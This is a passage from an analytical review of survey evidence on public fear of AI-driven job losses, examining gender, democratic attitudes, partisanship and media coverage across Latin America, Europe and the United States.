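These waves end where the Latin American ones begin, so they provide no direct test of whether the gap faded. The 2024 Eurobarometer does show that a gap existed seven years later. Besides the four points on job losses, 66% of men and 59% of women viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 57% of men and 49% of women thought the technology could make accurate decisions at work. The same share of men and women, 16%, viewed letting software fire workers automatically as positive. A single wave cannot show whether the four-point gap on job losses was wider or narrower in 2017.

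Americans show a larger gap. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 55% of women and 46% of men in Pew's August 2024 survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Only 7% of women were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of men. They add that women were often warier than men in Pew's earlier surveys too. A nine-point gap almost two years after ChatGPT's release is evidence against the idea that gender differences generally disappear as people get used to AI, though Pew's question covers much more than jobs.

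The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025. In most of the countries, women were more likely than men to see generative AI as a threat to their job security. In Britain, 41% of women and 34% of men did. In the Netherlands that year, among workers who thought AI might replace them, women were slightly more worried than men, according to Digital Watch's *AI sparks worry over job loss and skill decline*.

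*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found that men were more afraid than women of being replaced at work, scoring 2.95 against 2.83. The study compared 1,151 men and women on nine kinds of anxiety and attitude. Men also scored higher on unease about interacting with AI, while women scored higher on what the study calls technoparanoia and on fear of machines turning against people. The result on jobs is fragile. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and with nine comparisons the odds of at least one such gap are considerable. Still, women can be more worried about AI in general and less worried about a particular harm. If women in Latin America were slightly less afraid for jobs than men in 2017, that would be unusual but not unheard of.

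### Exposure to job losses

Researchers have proposed several reasons why women worry more. The most obvious is that they may have more to lose. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) cites research showing that women hold a disproportionate share of the clerical and other office jobs most exposed to AI. Women are also underrepresented in the technical occupations that stand to gain from it.

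But women remain warier when researchers compare people in similar positions. Gnambs and Appel still found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations after allowing for age, schooling and whether people had white-collar work, manual work or no job. The raw correlation of −0.12 corresponds to a difference of about 0.24, so these characteristics accounted for little of the gap. The employment categories are a crude measure of exposure, though, because a secretary and a surgeon would both count as white-collar.

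Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and her colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. Women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs that AI was likely to complement and in jobs at risk of automation (Fortune, 2026). The researchers still count exposure as one of two causes of the gap. Exposure can make women in vulnerable jobs more worried than women in safe jobs, but it cannot explain why women in safe jobs worry more than men in safe jobs.

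### Use of AI tools

Men use generative AI more than women. Stephany and Duszynski found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women in the British government's tracker used it for personal purposes at least once a week in 2023 and 2024. The gap was widest among people aged 18 to 24, at 35.9% of men and 22.0% of women. They also cite an American survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women had ever used it, and a Danish one in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. *Factors Associated with AI Use in a Norwegian Sample* cites a synthesis of 18 studies that found the gap nearly everywhere, and adds that differences in occupation may not fully explain it.

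People who use these tools worry less. In the Exeter survey, 48% of British non-users and 21% of users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, a difference of 27 points. Women use AI less than men, but this would explain only part of the seven-point gap in worry between them. If men's rate of use exceeds women's by 13 points, as in the American survey, the difference in use would account for 13% of 27 points, or about 3.5 of the seven. If the difference is only five points, as in weekly use in Britain, it would account for less than 1.5.

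Even these figures rest on the assumption that using AI reduces worry, when it is just as plausible that worried people avoid AI. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women reported more anxiety about AI, less knowledge of it and less use, but a study that measures all three at once cannot show which came first. Some women may also use AI less because of their employer's rules, whatever they think of the technology. In an American study reported by The Washington Times (2025), women were more likely than men to obey a ban on AI tools, and use jumped among both when employers explicitly allowed them.

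The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from people who work on AI. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, of whom 98% had used a chatbot. In this group, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited, a gap of 13 points compared with nine among the public. The gap in excitement was wider, with 53% of men and 30% of women more excited than concerned. The experts had spoken or published at AI conferences and chose to answer, so they do not represent the whole profession, and the women may work on different subjects from the men. But a lack of experience with AI is very unlikely to explain the women's greater concern.

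### Attitudes to risk

Magistro and her colleagues give more weight to people's general attitude to risk. According to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), they asked respondents to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the guaranteed money suggests a dislike of risk. They then related these choices to respondents' views of AI.

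Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 on a scale of whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, according to NDTV. The women's average was 11% higher, which some reports misstated as women being "11% more likely" to think that the risks are greater. Both averages lie below the middle of a ten-point scale, so the typical woman in the study did not think that the risks outweighed the benefits, though she was less sure of this than the typical man.

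The best evidence that a dislike of uncertainty explains the gap comes from varying how certain the benefits were. Women and men were about equally supportive of AI that was guaranteed to create jobs, but women's support was significantly lower when the effect on jobs was uncertain. Exposure and lack of experience cannot easily account for this, because the same kinds of people answered in both cases.

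Women might instead expect the gains from AI to go mostly to men, who hold most of the technical jobs, and so see an uncertain benefit as one they were unlikely to receive. Their caution would then reflect a judgement about the labour market more than a taste for safety. Women in the study were also six to seven points more likely than men to say that they did not know what AI's benefits were. Cremaschi and colleagues dropped incomplete answers, which may have removed some of the most hesitant women and made the gap look too small.

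Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's worries about privacy, mental health, the climate and jobs are a reasonable response to unaddressed harms rather than a matter of temperament, and that these worries keep women from using AI. In their data, the gender gap in weekly AI use was 16.8 points among people worried about AI's effects on mental health, compared with 5.3 points overall. But the gap was still 4.7 points among people optimistic about AI's effect on society, so most of the overall gap exists without any such worry.

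The most striking figure is a gender gap of 45.7 points among people who worried about mental health and also knew a lot about AI, but it comes from a small subgroup. The paper reports results for any combination with at least 50 respondents, and with 25 women and 25 men the margin of error can reach 28 points. The gap was only six points among those who worried about both mental health and jobs, which suggests that more worry does not simply mean a wider gap.

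The researchers also matched respondents aged 18 to 35 from the 2023 wave with similar people from 2024. In pairs where the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, AI use rose from 14% to 34% among women and from 22% to 38% among men. Only the increase among women was statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that optimism matters more for women's use. But the two increases differ by only four points and both estimates are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that women and men respond differently.

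## Whether views of democracy and political leaning still predict worry

Support for democracy became a weaker predictor of Latin Americans' fear of automation after 2017. The relationship was never strong, but in 2020 it still predicted fear better than any other personal characteristic in the study by Cremaschi and colleagues. They describe a larger change, in which support for democracy, like gender, strongly affected fear in 2017 and then almost stopped mattering. Left–right position was an unreliable predictor throughout. Political differences changed much more in the United States, where Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 but less worried by 2026.

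### Views of democracy in the four waves

Latinobarómetro asks people whether democracy is always best, whether authoritarian rule can be acceptable, or whether the type of government makes no difference to them. The table gives the coefficients for each answer in the models covering all 16 countries. The selection procedure left the question out of the 2018 and 2023 models.

| Democratic preference | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
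|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference | −0.200 | – | +0.040 | – |
| Authoritarian rule can be acceptable | +0.076 | – | +0.033 | – |
| Democracy is always best | +0.124 | – | −0.073 | – |
| Mutual information with fear | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |

In 2017 the widest gap was between people who thought democracy was best and people to whom it made no difference:

$$e^{0.124-(-0.200)} = e^{0.324} \approx 1.38$$

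The odds of a more fearful answer were thus 38% higher in one group than in the other, a gap of about six percentage points when three-quarters of people agree. That is twice the gender gap in the same wave. The paper is inconsistent about what the signs of its coefficients mean, but positive ones probably indicate more fear, in which case supporters of democracy were the more worried group. By 2020 they were the less worried group, and the odds ratio had shrunk to 1.12, a gap of under three points.

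The claim that the effect "almost disappears" comes from the models of single countries, where a relationship this weak is easy to miss. Mutual information uses all the respondents in a wave, and it remained statistically significant in every wave. If views of democracy and fear were unrelated, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.00025. Even the 2023 value of 0.0009 is more than three times that. In 2020, democratic preference ranked above the national economic outlook (0.0013) and education (0.0012). It dropped near the bottom of the list only in 2023.

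In 2017, knowing someone's view of democracy removed less than 0.3% of the uncertainty about their answer on robots, so it is also wrong to describe that year's effects as "strong".

Two related attitudes predicted worry slightly better in 2023 than in 2017. The value for satisfaction with democracy rose from 0.0005 to 0.0017, and the value for trust in government rose from 0.0003 to 0.0012. By 2023, whether people thought democracy was working predicted their worry better than whether they preferred it to the alternatives.

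Support for democracy barely changed over this period, so a large change in it cannot explain the fading. LAPOP Lab's *Pulse of Democracy* (2023), which reports on a separate series of surveys, puts support in Latin America and the Caribbean at 58% in 2016–17 and 59% in 2023. Support did vary widely between countries, from 75% in Uruguay to 48% in Guatemala, but the published coefficients of the 16-country models include none for country. If people happened to be more afraid of robots in countries where democracy has less support, the models would show a link between the two attitudes even if they were unrelated within every country.

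### Fear of automation and acceptance of undemocratic rule

The change of survey question could also have produced the reversal between 2017 and 2020. We can check this because Latinobarómetro asked both kinds of question in 2020. *The Robots are Coming for Our Jobs* (Prieto and Titelman, 2024) uses both the personal statement, that robots would take the respondent's job within ten years, and the societal one, that AI and robots would eliminate more jobs than they create. Cremaschi and colleagues used only the personal statement for 2020, which gives the impression that Latinobarómetro had dropped the societal one.

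The extra question also helps to explain the drop in fear after 2017. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), the average answer to the societal question was about 3.0 in 2017. Prieto and Titelman's regression implies an average of roughly 2.7 to 2.85 in 2020, compared with about 2.45 for the personal question. Worry about jobs in society therefore probably fell, but the switch to a personal question produced roughly half to three-quarters of the apparent drop. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover slightly different countries and respondents.

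Prieto and Titelman found that in 2020, worry about jobs in society had no clear relationship with support for democracy, while people who feared for their own job were slightly less supportive. The 2017 pattern had apparently disappeared by 2020, and not just because of the new wording. If the wording were the only reason for the reversal, people who worried about jobs in society should still have been the stronger supporters of democracy.

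Prieto and Titelman mainly study whether fear of automation makes people more willing to accept authoritarian rule. They used answers given in 2020 by more than 20,000 people in 18 countries, and measured authoritarian preference by agreement that an undemocratic government would be acceptable if it solved problems. They also built an index of economic insecurity from four questions about people's expected finances, risk of losing their job, ability to save and the social security they could count on. This let them split any link between fear and politics into a part that runs through economic insecurity and a part that does not.

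People with more of either worry were more accepting of undemocratic government. The estimate was 0.043 for worry about one's own job and 0.070 for worry about jobs in society. These figures appear to be standardised, which would mean that a person one standard deviation more worried about jobs in society was 0.07 standard deviations more accepting, a very small difference. Economic insecurity explained almost none of this link, since insecure people were not clearly more authoritarian once the researchers controlled for their worries about automation.

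Prieto and Titelman suggest that people fear losing status, or dislike what machines do to working life, even when their income is safe. But their survey has no measure of status. Their "non-economic" path is whatever remains after removing economic insecurity, and it could include quite different things.

One of these is the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out, since all three questions used a scale of agreement. That habit alone would make fear of robots and acceptance of undemocratic government rise together, and it could produce an estimate of 0.07 even if it were uncommon. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the question on democratic preference offers three different answers instead of a scale of agreement, and supporters of democracy by that measure were also slightly less afraid in 2020.

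Differences between countries may also matter here. Prieto and Titelman list sex, age, education and income as controls, but not country. In Brazil, 34% strongly agreed that robots would take their workplace and over 40% strongly agreed that machines would eliminate more jobs than they create. In Chile, fewer than 7% strongly agreed with either statement.

### Which way the influence runs

Prieto and Titelman's results do not show whether fear of automation turns people against democracy. People who have already lost faith in their government may expect it to handle new technology badly, and a long recession could cause both the fear and the loss of faith.

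Experiments can test whether beliefs about AI affect views of democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought that AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it creates them, after allowing for other political and social differences. The paper then reports experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, who saw a future in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs (LMU, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, 2026). Those who saw the job-replacing future reported more erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development.

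This is good evidence that beliefs about AI and jobs can affect attitudes to democracy, at least for a few minutes. The experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so it is unclear how much the gloomy one lowered trust and how much the hopeful one raised it. They also did not test whether attitudes to democracy affect beliefs about AI and jobs, and both effects could occur at once. Satisfaction with democracy is also different from a preference for it, since a person can be deeply dissatisfied with an elected government and still want elections.

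### Education

Cremaschi and colleagues name education and ideology as the two predictors that lasted. They describe education as the most consistent predictor, with the least educated the most afraid. But the coefficient for low education is negative in every wave except 2018, and a consistent predictor should not change sign. The 2018 wave is again the one whose figures for fear do not match Latinobarómetro's public file. The paper also gives no coefficient for medium or high education that year, although the three coefficients should add up to zero.

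The mutual information between education level and fear was at most 0.0050 in any one wave, but 0.0117 when the researchers combined all four. That can happen only if the mix of education levels differed greatly between the waves with more fear and those with less. Education levels across a whole region do not change that quickly, so the education categories in at least one wave were probably not comparable with the rest.

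The claim that less educated people were more afraid is also less certain than the paper suggests. In Prieto and Titelman's analysis of the 2020 wave, people with a university education were less worried about their own job, by 0.08 points on the four-point scale. This supports the conclusion of Cremaschi and colleagues, but it matches their coefficients only if negative numbers mean more fear. The results on democracy from the same wave match only if positive numbers mean more fear. Both sets of results could be right if there is a problem with the education variable, which the combined figure also suggests.

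What predicts worry may also depend on whether a survey asks about jobs in society or the respondent's own job. Prieto and Titelman found that people with higher incomes were more worried about jobs in society, but not about their own. Cremaschi and colleagues found the largest education effect in the 2017 wave, the one wave for which they used the question about society.

### Left and right

Cremaschi and colleagues say that left-leaning people were more afraid in 2017 and 2018, and that this pattern became less consistent or even reversed by 2023. The coefficients for all 16 countries do not fit that account well.

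| Position | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.010 | −0.027 | – | +0.020 |
| Centre | +0.135 | −0.076 | – | +0.072 |
| Right | −0.125 | +0.103 | – | −0.092 |

If negative numbers mean more fear, as the paper's results section states, the right was more afraid than the left in 2017, and the centre, which the paper describes as consistently less concerned, was the most afraid in 2018. If positive numbers mean more fear, the left was more afraid than the right in 2017 but less afraid in 2018. Under either interpretation, the left was not the most fearful of the three groups in any wave, yet the paper's conclusion singles out people on the left as particularly concerned.

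The differences between left and right were also modest, with an odds ratio between 1.12 and 1.14 in each of the three waves, or roughly two to three points of agreement. In 2020 the procedure excluded ideology, and its mutual information with fear was no longer statistically significant. The regional average may hide stronger relationships in particular countries. In Colombia, ideology was the main predictor, followed by education.

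Prieto and Titelman also found no overall relationship in 2020 between left–right position and worry about either one's own job or jobs in society. People who feared for their own job did feel more economically insecure (0.047), and insecure people placed themselves slightly further left (−0.026), but the resulting indirect effect, the product of the two estimates, is negligible (about −0.001). The paper's conclusion links worry about jobs in society to the political right, but its abstract reports no significant relationship, and the estimate of 0.006 supports the abstract.

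An earlier study of 15 European countries, which Prieto and Titelman set out to extend, did find that people who feared for their own job leaned left, while people who feared for jobs in society leaned right. The explanation is that people who may lose their income want redistribution, while people who see a familiar way of life under threat want to protect it.

North American results suggest that the same belief about AI can be more common on the left in one country and on the right in another. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They asked how a company's use of generative AI would affect its profits, prices, product quality and workers. The largest group (37.5%) expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only firms. Another 33.5% thought it would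 mostly make workers better at their jobs, 17% did not know, and 12% expected little difference.

Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 than those who thought it would help workers. Canadians who expected replacement were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with ties to trade unions. People who thought AI would help workers leaned towards the party of educated city dwellers, which was the Democrats in the United States and the Liberals in Canada. Fear of replacement may therefore have less to do with left and right than with which party attracts people who feel left behind by the modern economy.

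These votes took place before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about it cannot have caused them. Party loyalty may have shaped the beliefs, or people's work and education may have shaped both. People who expected replacement were keener to tax and regulate AI and to reduce immigration, while the hopeful group preferred education and retraining. Exposure to AI does not necessarily push workers to the left. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect higher earnings, and that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution.

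### Four groups of Latin Americans

A single attitude may predict little when a combination of attitudes predicts more. Cremaschi and colleagues looked for such combinations with latent class analysis, a method that sorts people into groups nobody observed directly. It assumes that each group has its own typical answers, and that within a group the answers to different questions are unrelated:

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_J=x_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(X_j=x_j\mid C=k)$$

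The left side is the probability of one full set of answers to *J* questions. *K* is the number of groups, π is each group's share of the population, and the last term is the probability that a member of group *k* gives a particular answer. The software searches for the values that best reproduce the real answers. The researchers left out both fear of automation and country.

| Group | Trust the government at least somewhat | Expect the economy to worsen | Democracy is always best | Feared job losses, 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
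|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Institutionalists | 85% | 9% | 68% | 76% | 42% | 45% |
| Disillusioned Pessimists | 4% | 85% | 51% | 74% | 48% | 48% |
| Moderate Progressives | 11% | 25% | 52% | 76% | 45% | 49% |
| Distrustful Urbanites | 5% | 16% | 47% | 79% | 47% | 48% |

The groups are up to 81 points apart on trust in government, but never more than six on fear of automation. Many of the differences in fear are statistically significant, because the samples are so large that a gap of a few points rarely arises by chance. But they are too small to help much in predicting who is afraid.

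The pessimists had the highest total agreement of the four groups in 2020 but the lowest in 2017, and in 2023 they were one point behind the Moderate Progressives. They had the largest share who strongly agreed in 2020 and 2023, by one point each time. These figures only partly support the researchers' statement that the pessimists were consistently the most fearful.

Some of the names and descriptions are misleading. The paper reports that the Distrustful Urbanites endorse democracy "at relatively high rates", but their rate, 47%, is the lowest of any group. The Moderate Progressives have the smallest share of people on the left, at 23%. The paper describes the pessimists as living mostly in smaller towns, but 54% of them live in a large city or a capital, almost as many as the 57% of Distrustful Urbanites who do.

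There may not be four natural groups. The researchers' measure of model fit kept improving as they added groups, up to the maximum of ten they tried. They chose four partly because the result was easier to interpret. The analysis reasonably summarizes how political trust and economic hope go together in Latin America, but it adds little to the explanation of fear of automation.

### Republicans and Democrats

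Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI was not yet a strongly polarising issue in the United States, Germany or Italy in late 2024. Republicans and Democrats nevertheless differed over it, and the difference has since reversed. Anderson and Bishop (2025) give Pew's results by party in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew (2025) reports for that year.

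| Wave | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 46% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about 13 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the jump around ChatGPT's release was not partisan. Afterwards, concern fell nine points among Republicans and rose five among Democrats. As with the opposite movements among older and younger adults, this split is not visible in the national average. Both changes are well outside the margin of error, which is around 2.5 points before allowing for weighting if about half of each sample leaned towards each party.

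By 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans on several measures. Quinnipiac University found in March that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The gap was much wider among those who were "very concerned", at 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. The parties may already have differed in strength of feeling in 2025, even though their shares in Pew's wave that year were equal.

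Democrats and Republicans differ more about AI's effect on jobs than about its overall effect. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on employment over the next ten years. For its impact on the country as a whole, the figures were 41% and 36%. When the centre asked people about their own work in February and March, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Those shares include people without a job. Among those who were working, the shares were about 48% and 30%.

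Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of the industry. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to trust AI.

Borwein and colleagues found a link between expecting replacement and voting for Trump among Americans they interviewed in November 2023, when Republicans were still the more concerned party in Pew's surveys. The parties have since switched places, so the link may no longer hold.

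The change of president in January 2025 is a plausible cause, since partisans usually trust a government led by their own side. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, which suggests that Democrats' doubts were not about regulation in general. But Pew's surveys are too far apart to show whether the parties converged before or after the change of president, and in Jones' daily surveys the partisan split was already opening in late 2024.

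Lack of experience with AI is a poor explanation for Democrats' greater worry. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. People who use AI are usually less worried about it, so on this basis we would expect Democrats to worry less. Their greater worry may instead reflect the kind of work they do, if more of them have office jobs where AI is both useful and a threat.

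## Media attention and political messages as explanations

People may worry more about AI when journalists and politicians discuss it often, and less when they discuss it rarely. News outlets published five to six times as many AI stories in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the six months before, and over much the same period concern among Americans rose by 14 points in Pew's surveys. In experiments, reading a short text can change people's answers about AI by several points. But there is little evidence that worry eases when coverage falls, and fear of job losses has often not risen and fallen with the volume of news.

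Cremaschi and colleagues attribute the 2018 peak in fear in Latin America partly to media attention, and they think media attention and the spread of AI probably caused the 2023 rise. They also suggest that changing political narratives may explain why support for democracy stopped predicting fear. They measured neither coverage nor narratives, so these explanations are guesses. The 2018 peak needs no explanation because it does not appear in Latinobarómetro's own data.

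A proper test of these explanations would need a count of media coverage over several years, opinion surveys from the same places and times, and experiments that give different messages to randomly chosen people. Researchers have done all three, but rarely for the same country and period.

### The amount of coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They paid online workers to read the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. The share of articles about AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the technology collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Despite its title, the paper measures one newspaper's coverage, which may not match what readers thought.

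*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews later counts, several of which found that AI coverage began to rise sharply between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI since 1991 came from 2018 alone. Another, based on leading English-language outlets, found that coverage peaked in 2018 and then declined. This peak in coverage, at least in English, does not by itself show that public fear also peaked that year.

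Ryazanov and colleagues also did their own count of articles mentioning AI on 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after. They call this a tenfold rise in the abstract, but these averages give a factor of 6.4. Even that may be too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

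A second count suggests that any exaggeration is modest. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) used a media database instead of Google, and covered one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines about AI rose 5.2-fold between the same two half-years, from 273 to 1,409.

Coverage grew about as much in Latin America. The first Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) analysed 17,384 online news articles from 12 countries, published between late 2022 and May 2023. According to its chapter on public perception, *Percepción*, AI news increased sixfold and tweets about AI tripled. Both began to rise steeply only in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

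Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, followed 703 outlets from January 2018 to November 2023. They found that coverage came in spikes that coincided with major product developments and policy debates. None of these counts goes beyond 2023, so they cannot show whether coverage fell in the years when concern in Pew's surveys stayed level.

### The tone of coverage

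For most of its history, AI received favourable press coverage. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over 30 years. A study involving Opgenhaffen, a media researcher at KU Leuven, also found more optimism than pessimism in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. In Britain in 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

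Although this coverage was mostly positive, particular fears became more common. In the New York Times data, the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of the technology more than tripled since the 1980s. Mentions of harm to jobs also increased, while the idea that AI would make work easier became less common. These trends are approximate because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present even if only one of three workers saw it in a paragraph. When they checked this rule for one topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

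Coverage became more negative after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to find sentences about risk, crime, deception and similar subjects, and the share of AI articles containing at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The total number of AI articles also grew, so the 18 sites went from publishing about 50 a month with such sentences to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, they would still have published about 317, which means roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the greater number of articles and the rest from the change in tone.

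The researchers then read 200 of these sentences from each period. One coder judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Many of the new dangers were specific, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences describing vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%.

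*An Alien in the Newsroom* measured a 26% fall in positive feeling in headlines and a 59% rise in negative feeling. Its index of "AI anxiety" rose by 61% in the regional papers but fell by 7% in the national ones. The index is based on features such as clickbait and headlines in which AI acts on its own, so it measures how much a headline mystifies AI more than how frightening the headline is.

Other studies of the same months describe the tone of news coverage as neutral or favourable. Xian and colleagues found this overall, though articles on regulation and security were less favourable. But about 12% of their articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. In ILIA's data, 42% of Latin American news articles were positive about AI and 13% were negative, while 23% of tweets were positive and 31% were negative. The difference was greatest in Argentina,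 Chile and Uruguay, where 9% of news articles but 51% of tweets were negative.

Brazilian news was nearly twice as negative as the regional average, yet 63% of Brazilian tweets were neutral. In Latinobarómetro's surveys, Brazilians were unusually likely to choose extreme answers, so tweets don't seem to reflect the population's views well.

Researchers disagree about the tone of more recent coverage. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found that coverage was cautious and emphasized everyday uses. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a global study in which most headlines were neutral and more were negative than positive. Carma, a media-monitoring company, rated 57% of coverage in 2025 as positive. It also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that the media overstated the public's excitement in most of them, according to Middle East AI News' *Global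 AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

Favourable coverage can still worry people. Most of these studies count a report as positive if it says a new program drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, but that report may worry junior lawyers. The tone of the news is therefore weak evidence of its effect on readers.

### Political narratives from 2017 to 2023

In the late 2010s, the best-known story about automation centred on an estimate by the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that up to 47% of American jobs could be at risk. The estimate counted jobs that machines might become able to do, but it was easy to read as a forecast that nearly half of workers would lose their jobs. Some politicians and financial elites promoted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as protection against unemployment caused by automation (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson,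 2023). Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 American presidential election around this argument.

Another narrative at the time presented AI as a race between countries or companies. CSET's *Contending Frames* analyzed more than 4,000 articles from three news outlets between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles with this theme grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. A reader could find the race alarming without thinking about jobs, so more AI coverage does not necessarily mean more coverage of job losses.

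There is little evidence that Latin Americans worried less about automation in 2020 because they heard less about it, although the pandemic presumably pushed robots out of the news that year. Coverage in the English-language outlets had been declining since 2018, before the pandemic, and ILIA's count of Latin American news starts only in late 2022. The large drop in measured fear between 2017 and 2020 also came partly from the switch to asking about respondents personally.

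The warnings of 2023 were more dramatic. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that AI needed regulation. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. An editorial in Nature objected that talk of a future AI doomsday was distracting from present harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed in November, too late to have contributed to the rise Pew had measured by early August.

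The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* compared AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. In all three newspapers, journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

The number of AI bills in the US Congress also rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. But Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States, so most voters probably heard little about AI from parties. Any messages that moved opinion in 2023 more likely came from technology executives, researchers and journalists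 than from election campaigns.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage in six countries, found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasised different AI risks and used politicised language. Reading such different coverage might contribute to the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' views on AI, though the study did not examine readers.

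### Experiments that vary the message

The level of concern in surveys and the number of articles about AI can rise together without one causing the other. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts.

Battiston and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group read no statement, and everyone else read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

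| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention from 64% in the control group to about 71%. The 12-point increase in mentions of job losses is harder to interpret, because participants had just read about job losses and may have been repeating the text. They had answered the question about AI's effect on employment before reading anything, so the experiment does not show whether the statements changed what they expected to happen.

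The statements did not make people more willing to act. Participants could choose to support an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered this by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of the whole sample went on to sign. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who were initially negative, so the messages brought opinions closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which tend to look for divisive issues, had not taken up AI as an issue.

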